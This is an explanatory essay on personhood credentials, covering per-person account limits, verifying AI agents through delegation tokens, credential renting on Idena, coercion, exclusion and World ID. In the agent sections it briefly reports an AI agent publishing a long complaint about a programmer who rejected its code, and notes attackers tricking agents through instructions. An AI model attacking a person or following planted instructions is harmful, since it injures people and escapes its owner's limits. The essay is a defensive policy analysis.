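Limits also make credentials harder to buy. Someone who can get only one credential from an issuer has more to lose by selling it than someone who can get another the next day. Services also have to set their own limits. Adler and colleagues expect that if a website let people verify any number of accounts with the same credential, "authentication farms" would appear, where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI.

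### What a limit per person would prevent

Sockpuppets are the most obvious target for personhood credentials. A social network could give each person one verified account, then label verified accounts, rank them higher or let users hide the rest. This wouldn't remove AI-written posts, and a scammer could still let AI run their one verified dating profile. But they couldn't run hundreds of verified profiles at once, and fewer seemingly independent accounts could spread a false story. The same limit would help sellers who want to ration free trials, concert tickets or anything else per person.

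Credentials could also make bans last. Adler and colleagues cite one estimate that the underground market in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. If the forum bans Maya, it can keep her code and refuse it next time without learning her name. Sandi could use the same method to stop a sender with a ruined score from starting again.

Adler and colleagues recommend short expiry dates to limit the damage from lost and stolen credentials. But in the simple scheme above, a new private key gives Maya a new code at every service, so her ban would end when she renewed her credential. The issuer could make her keep the same key, but it would then have to store more about her to recognize the key as hers. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that replacing credentials too readily may weaken the limit of one per person.

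They illustrate these benefits with invented companies and report no trials. The argument that a per-person limit makes mass deception more expensive is still strong, because it depends on arithmetic and holds even if AI becomes impossible to tell from a person. The added cost depends on the price of a stranger's credential.

### What the authors ask for

Adler and colleagues want governments and standards bodies to prepare for AI whether or not they adopt personhood credentials. For instance, US guidance on checking identity by video suggests asking applicants to move their heads to show that the video is live, but AI-generated video can increasingly pass this test. Adler and colleagues also ask for research into how common fake accounts are, because there is no standard way to measure this. Without an agreed count, their warning that AI could overwhelm the internet rests on trends in AI's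 capabilities and cost.

Jain and his co-authors ask governments to fund pilots of personhood credentials, preferably built on driving licences and passports. British Columbia was already issuing something similar. Governments could also use the credentials in their own public consultations and encourage websites that ask for identity documents, but don't need a name, to accept the credentials instead. If this worked, people would reveal less about themselves than they do now.

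Some services are not allowed to demand government identity documents, and the law is unclear on whether they could demand a credential based on one. Adler and colleagues also ask whether people should sometimes have a right to several verified pseudonyms. Someone might want to discuss an illness and local politics on the same site without readers connecting the two.

### Vouching for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, create another way to commit fraud. An agent may admit to being an AI but claim to represent a customer who does not exist. On an auction site, a seller could drive up the price with twenty agents that claim to represent rival bidders. If every agent had to present a code from its owner's credential, the site would receive the same code twenty times. It could then suspend the seller without knowing who they were, but a cheated buyer would still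 need the seller's name to sue.

Adler and colleagues think verifying agents could work even if it were voluntary. Owners with nothing to hide would verify their agents to gain trust, so people would become suspicious of unverified agents, which would push more owners to verify. Economists call this unraveling. That pressure would make the system less voluntary as it spread. Unraveling works only if honest owners can easily get a credential. Otherwise people will also distrust agents whose owners merely lack the right documents.

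A credential can show that some person is behind an agent, but not what that person has allowed it to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way to show both. Tobin South and another of the authors, Cedric Whitney, had also worked on the personhood paper. They build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone allow a calendar app to read their bookings on an airline's website, and on OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the user is. Their system uses three digital tokens:

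- A user token, from the service where the user logs in, identifies the user.
- An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long.

A travel site could check all three before letting an agent book a flight, and enforce a spending limit. South and colleagues don't think plain-language instructions are reliable enough to restrain an agent, since instructions can be ambiguous and attackers can trick the AI. They suggest that an AI model translate the user's wishes into strict rules, which the user approves and ordinary software enforces. Even if an attacker tricked the agent, it couldn't open a folder that the rules put off limits. They left for future work the question of how reliably AI can translate wishes into rules.

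South and colleagues suggest personhood credentials as one way to verify the user, so that a website for humans could also admit agents that act for real people. But these credentials don't combine easily with OpenID Connect, which generally relies on a central provider. South and colleagues acknowledge concerns that this allows central logging and tracking across sites. To keep Maya's activities separate, her agent's delegation token would have to point to her pseudonym at each service instead of to a common login. South and colleagues discuss credentials that reveal only selected facts as a more private alternative, though these need more work to use at scale.

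Standards groups have since begun to address how to identify AI agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper that South submitted on behalf of an OpenID Foundation group, reviews existing ways to secure agents and sets out an agenda for more autonomous ones. The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) presents this mainly as a problem for organizations that deploy agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) also covers how to authenticate agents and delegate authority to them. A company generally knows which employee is responsible for its agent. A personhood credential would be most useful in an anonymous marketplace, which has no record of who is responsible for a stranger's agent.

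## Objections to personhood credentials, the replies and the evidence

In August 2024 Manu Sporny, one of the paper's 32 authors, announced it on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. He asked the list's members, who design digital credentials professionally, whether they should build personhood credentials, and several replied with doubts.

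### Renting a person

Oskar van Deventer of TNO, a Dutch research institute, worried about people who would help an AI pose as human. He described a "PHC farm" (PHC stands for personhood credential), where hired people authenticate all day on an AI's behalf, much as workers in CAPTCHA farms solve puzzles for bots (van Deventer, 2024). He considered limiting each credential to two uses an hour and ten a day, but didn't know how anyone could enforce that. Enforcement is especially hard because the credential's privacy prevents anyone from seeing how often a holder uses it across different services. Only the software on the holder's phone could keep count, and a farm would tamper with that software.

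A credential farm would be less productive than a CAPTCHA farm. One worker can solve thousands of CAPTCHAs for the same website, but if the website allows only one account per credential, that worker can open only one account there per issuer. Adler and colleagues rely on this scarcity to keep credentials expensive, and on expiry dates or rechecks to limit how long a sold credential works.

Rechecks don't prevent renting, because the operator can bring the real holder back for each one. The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that was meant to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) followed it until a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

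Idena required all its members to log in at the same moment every one to three weeks and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. The photos in each puzzle formed a coherent story in one order but not in another. Bots could not pass, and even a very quick person could keep up only two or three accounts. Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by locking up 20% of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw this money, but doing so closed the account. Buyers had good reason to stay away because a seller could keep a copy of the key and withdraw the money right after the sale.

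Operators instead got other people to turn up for the puzzles, at best paying them, and kept control of the accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of accounts and about 48% of rewards. There is photographic evidence that an operator in Egypt used children.

Idena's attempt to bring these pools into the open made them more profitable. From March 2021 a pool could register its accounts together and run them all on one computer. Suppose a pool has *a* accounts, each of which earns *c* from the puzzle sessions and *m* from helping to run the network, and costs *t* in people's time. If a computer costs *n* to run, the pool's profit changed from

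a(c + m − t − n) to a(c + m − t) − n.

A pool of 100 accounts needed only one computer, which saved the cost of 99 others. Pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022. Because each computer had one vote, these large pools ended up with only about 2.4% of the votes.

The 40% figure is inferred from transaction patterns, such as many accounts acting at once and sending their earnings to one operator. Some members may have willingly handed their keys to someone they trusted. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this was rare, because hardly anyone advertised such a service or complained about being cheated by one.

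Idena also differs from what Adler and colleagues propose in that it paid people for having an account, while a credential based on a passport need not pay anything. But an operator of sockpuppets could pay people for the use of their credentials, and Idena's payments give a rough idea of the price. Its members could earn $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work each round. At those rates, renting credentials from the 3,334 people needed for 10,000 fake accounts on a service that accepts three issuers would cost roughly $6,700 to $46,700 a round. Many ordinary scammers could not afford that. A government easily could, although it would also have to recruit thousands of people and keep them quiet.

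Holders can rent out their credentials one service at a time, which weakens scarcity as a defence. If Maya never uses an auction site, she loses little by letting a stranger have her account there, and a ban would not affect her accounts elsewhere. Credentials should therefore work best on services where most people want their own account.

Personhood credentials would bring back some of the need for human labour that used to limit online deception, but the work would be much lighter than in a traditional troll farm. AI would write the posts, and the hired workers would only have to prove occasionally that they are human.

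### From proof of personhood to proof of age or citizenship

Downes, a Canadian who writes about learning and technology, thought the credential would probably work and would "almost certainly" be abused. He called it a "tiny leap" from verifying in person that someone is human to verifying that they are an adult, and from there to verifying their citizenship or membership in a political party.

Jain and his coauthors have already considered some of these steps. Adler and colleagues place their credential within a broader effort to let people prove single facts, such as being over 18. Jain wrote in 2023 that Taiwan might need proof of citizenship to protect its online debates. Adler and colleagues can reply that each proof reveals only one fact. This protects people's privacy, but a website that knows only that Maya isn't a citizen can still shut her out.

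Age checks have since spread without personhood credentials. Britain began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages in July 2025, and Australia began requiring large social networks to keep out children under 16 that December. Websites can use methods such as uploaded identity documents and face scans, which reveal more than a zero-knowledge proof of age would. Lawmakers demanded these checks, so holding back personhood credentials would not have prevented them. But Downes is right that a system for proving one fact privately makes it easier to ask for proof of others.

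The European Union's identity wallet, a phone app that can prove a person's legal identity or just a single fact about them, combines these functions by design. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. The regulation makes using the wallet voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use it. It also lets people use pseudonyms where no law requires them to identify themselves. In *Verifying Humanness*, a 2025 presentation, Ide and Sharma noted that the wallets were still in testing and that member states "should" integrate privacy tools such as zero-knowledge proofs. Europe's main protection against Downes's leap is therefore a law, which a later parliament could change.

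Even a voluntary credential can pressure people. On the W3C list, Allen (2024) warned of the "Clark Kent" risk. If someone asks Clark Kent to prove whether he belongs to a group of superheroes, refusing makes him look suspicious. Adler and colleagues expect similar suspicion to push honest owners to verify their AI agents, and they acknowledge that readers may dismiss people who choose not to verify themselves. They also accept that a hostile government could silence dissidents by denying them credentials. They propose audits, democratic oversight and a choice of issuers as safeguards. But such a government could ban the other issuers, so having a choice would help mainly where people already have some political freedom.

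Daniel Hardman, another member of the list, did not want institutions to decide who counts as a person. In a message that van Deventer quoted in his reply, Hardman also argued that the paper confuses personhood with identity. A woman remains a person even if she changes her name, moves to a country that later dissolves and develops Alzheimer's. A system that gives her only one credential has to recognize her as the same individual each time, so Hardman thought "human identity credential" would be a more accurate name.

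Hardman proposed that people's phones automatically exchange credentials when they meet, such as on a plane or in an orchestra. Someone might collect 10,000 of these, and software would look for issuers whom the other party had reason to trust. Hardman is right about the name, but his alternative solves a different problem. Someone running a thousand sockpuppets is also a person, and without a limit on credentials could give each fake account a few genuine ones. Hardman conceded that trust built this way would be "fuzzy".

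### Coercion and the second account

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks zero-knowledge proofs solve many privacy problems but objects to limiting people to one identity. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he points out that an ordinary person can get about five Google accounts today. Many people keep one account under their own name and another that their employer or relatives don't know about. A social network that allows only one account per person takes away this option, even if it never learns anyone's name. The network could allow several accounts, as Hitzig suggested, but Buterin expects companies to do whatever suits their business.

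He also worries about coercion. Someone who forces Maya to reveal her private key can compute her code for any service and, with access to the services' records, find all her accounts. Buterin notes that the United States was starting to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. A person with several accounts could show an official a harmless one and not mention the rest, but Maya couldn't do this if she had only one.

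One defence would have Maya's phone and the service compute each code together, so that she could not reveal it alone. Buterin thinks this would make coercion harder but not impossible, and the service would have to take part in every computation. An official could also pressure the service.

Buterin argues from voting that N identities should ideally cost N². Suppose one investor has ten times as much money in a project as another. If votes are for sale, she can buy ten times as many, and each is worth ten times as much to her because she has more at stake, so she gains 100 times as much from voting. A cost of N² would cancel this advantage. If the first identity cost $1, five would cost $25 and 10,000 would cost $100 million, compared with $10,000 at a flat fee of $1 each.

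Charging such a price directly would require knowing how many identities each person already had, which would undermine their privacy. Buterin acknowledges that his ideal is hard to achieve and settles for an approximation in which services accept many kinds of identity, such as passports, Google accounts and vouching by friends. Most people have some of these, and each additional kind is harder to get.

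Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, but with a firm limit on credentials per person, so that services can restrict fake accounts. Buterin considers any well-known limit dangerous, because if everyone has five identities, an official can demand to see all five. The two goals conflict if issuers check with one another for duplicates, as Adler and colleagues suggest they might. Those checks would make fake accounts harder to create but also remove the spare identities Buterin wants people to have.

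Buterin's objection is hard to answer when someone fears their government. It matters less when they only want to hide their name from a website, because a pseudonym backed by a credential reveals far less than a photo of a driving licence.

### Who would be left out

Personhood credentials risk excluding more than the 850 million people without official identity documents. Adler and colleagues also cite an estimate that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions. They hope credentials will be easier for this group to get, and suggest that services require them only for optional features. New Design Congress' *The Digital Identity Event Horizon* calls for stronger protection, including a legal right to opt out of biometrics and mandatory alternatives for people who do.

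Biometrics exclude some people too. In October 2024, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people for a study of what users want from personhood credentials. One man told them that his father's fingerprints had blurred from years of construction work. Participants watched a video about the credentials and discussed how they would feel about them in six settings, from banking to social media. They then sketched their own designs and answered a short survey.

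Governments were the most trusted issuers overall, and participants generally preferred credentials based on government documents, except for use on social media and with AI chatbots. One participant said she was "not fool" enough to give the government another layer of surveillance over her social media. This is awkward for the proposal, because passports and driving licences are the easiest basis for a credential, and social media is among the places a credential would be most useful.

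Some participants saw clear benefits. A woman who earned money from online surveys suspected that bots were taking her places, and a gamer was tired of playing against them. Others misunderstood the technology even after the video. One feared that a credential would reveal her criminal record to an employer. Another wanted companies to share synchronized records to catch misuse, which would defeat the purpose of unlinkable pseudonyms.

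Participants also worried that people would sell their credentials or share them with relatives who had helped set them up. They suggested repeated face or fingerprint scans and blocks on logins from unfamiliar places. These measures would make both harder, but they would also collect more of the data that a personhood credential is meant to protect.

The study provides little evidence about the people most likely to be excluded. Of the 23 participants, 87% had a bachelor's degree, 65% had a background in technology, and all already used services that required verification. The settings also included banks and employers that run background checks, which usually need to know someone's legal name. A personhood credential doesn't reveal that name, so some answers may be about ordinary identity checks. In the later *Verifying Humanness*, Ide and Sharma reported 27 participants in their interviews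 and design sessions, still too few to estimate how common any particular view is.

In 2024 Jain told Microsoft Research that he and his collaborators were "only a small subset" of the people who would deal with these systems, and that the next step was to gather feedback.

### Would credentials stop AI-powered deception?

The proposal assumes that AI can't defeat sound cryptography. But a scheme can look sound for years and still fail. SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, was a candidate for a US standard. It had been under public review for more than four years when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack recovered a private key in about an hour on a single processor core, and SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure.

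This attack shows that years of expert review can miss a fatal flaw. People found this one, but a capable AI might be the first to find the next. The attack doesn't show that the schemes in wide use today are weak, and an attack on one scheme doesn't automatically work against others or against the hash functions that produce Maya's codes.

In a similar attack on a deployed personhood credential, an attacker who worked out the private keys that match the issuer's list of public keys could pose as any holder on the list. They could also compute the holders' past codes and, with the services' records, link each holder's accounts. The issuer could replace the keys, but this would not make the old accounts private again.

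Credentials would also miss some kinds of deception even if the cryptography worked. If a government set up a front research centre abroad and hired local people who didn't know whom they were working for, the staff could all obtain genuine credentials because they are real people.

A limit on accounts per person does little to stop deception that needs only a few sources who seem credible. Someone could invent seven journalists and offer articles to news sites under their names, and a personhood credential doesn't confirm a name or a profession. If a site accepted credentials from three issuers and allowed one account per credential, each person could open three accounts, so three people could pose as all seven journalists. Credentials would be more useful against thousands of AI-run accounts that comment on the articles and repost them.

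A single AI agent can cause trouble as well. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, which argues for personhood credentials, opens with an agent called MJ Rathbun that published a long complaint about a programmer who had rejected its code. A credential could have shown that someone was responsible for the agent, and the programmer's project could have banned that person. The credential would not have kept the complaint off a blog that did not require one.

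Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, objects to the whole approach. He told the *Washington Post*, as reported in Futurism's *Deep Fakery*, that people would have to change their behaviour under such schemes because of problems that AI companies created, when the companies could do more to make their products safe. His remedy is incomplete, because safer products from the big companies would not stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. But his complaint about fairness is reasonable, since employees of OpenAI and Microsoft helped to write the proposal and the public would have to enrol.

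### World ID in use

World ID, the iris-scanning system formerly called Worldcoin, is the closest to a large field test. The project reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and Buterin said it had more than 10 million users by June 2025. Proof of Humanity, which relies on people vouching for one another, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

World ID regularly gives its users its own cryptocurrency, so its growth shows that millions of people will accept an iris scan, but not that they want proof of personhood. People who enrol for the money may also be willing to rent out their accounts, as people did on Idena. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that, according to the company's white paper, determined attackers may fool or compromise the scanner.

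Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that several governments had investigated or restricted Worldcoin, and that some had since lifted their restrictions. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred the company behind Worldcoin from paying people for iris scans, because payment could interfere with free consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data that the project had collected from Kenyans.

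A court order to delete every iris record conflicts with the limit of one credential per person. A biometric issuer has to keep some record of a person's iris to recognize that they have already enrolled. Without that record, the same person can enrol again.
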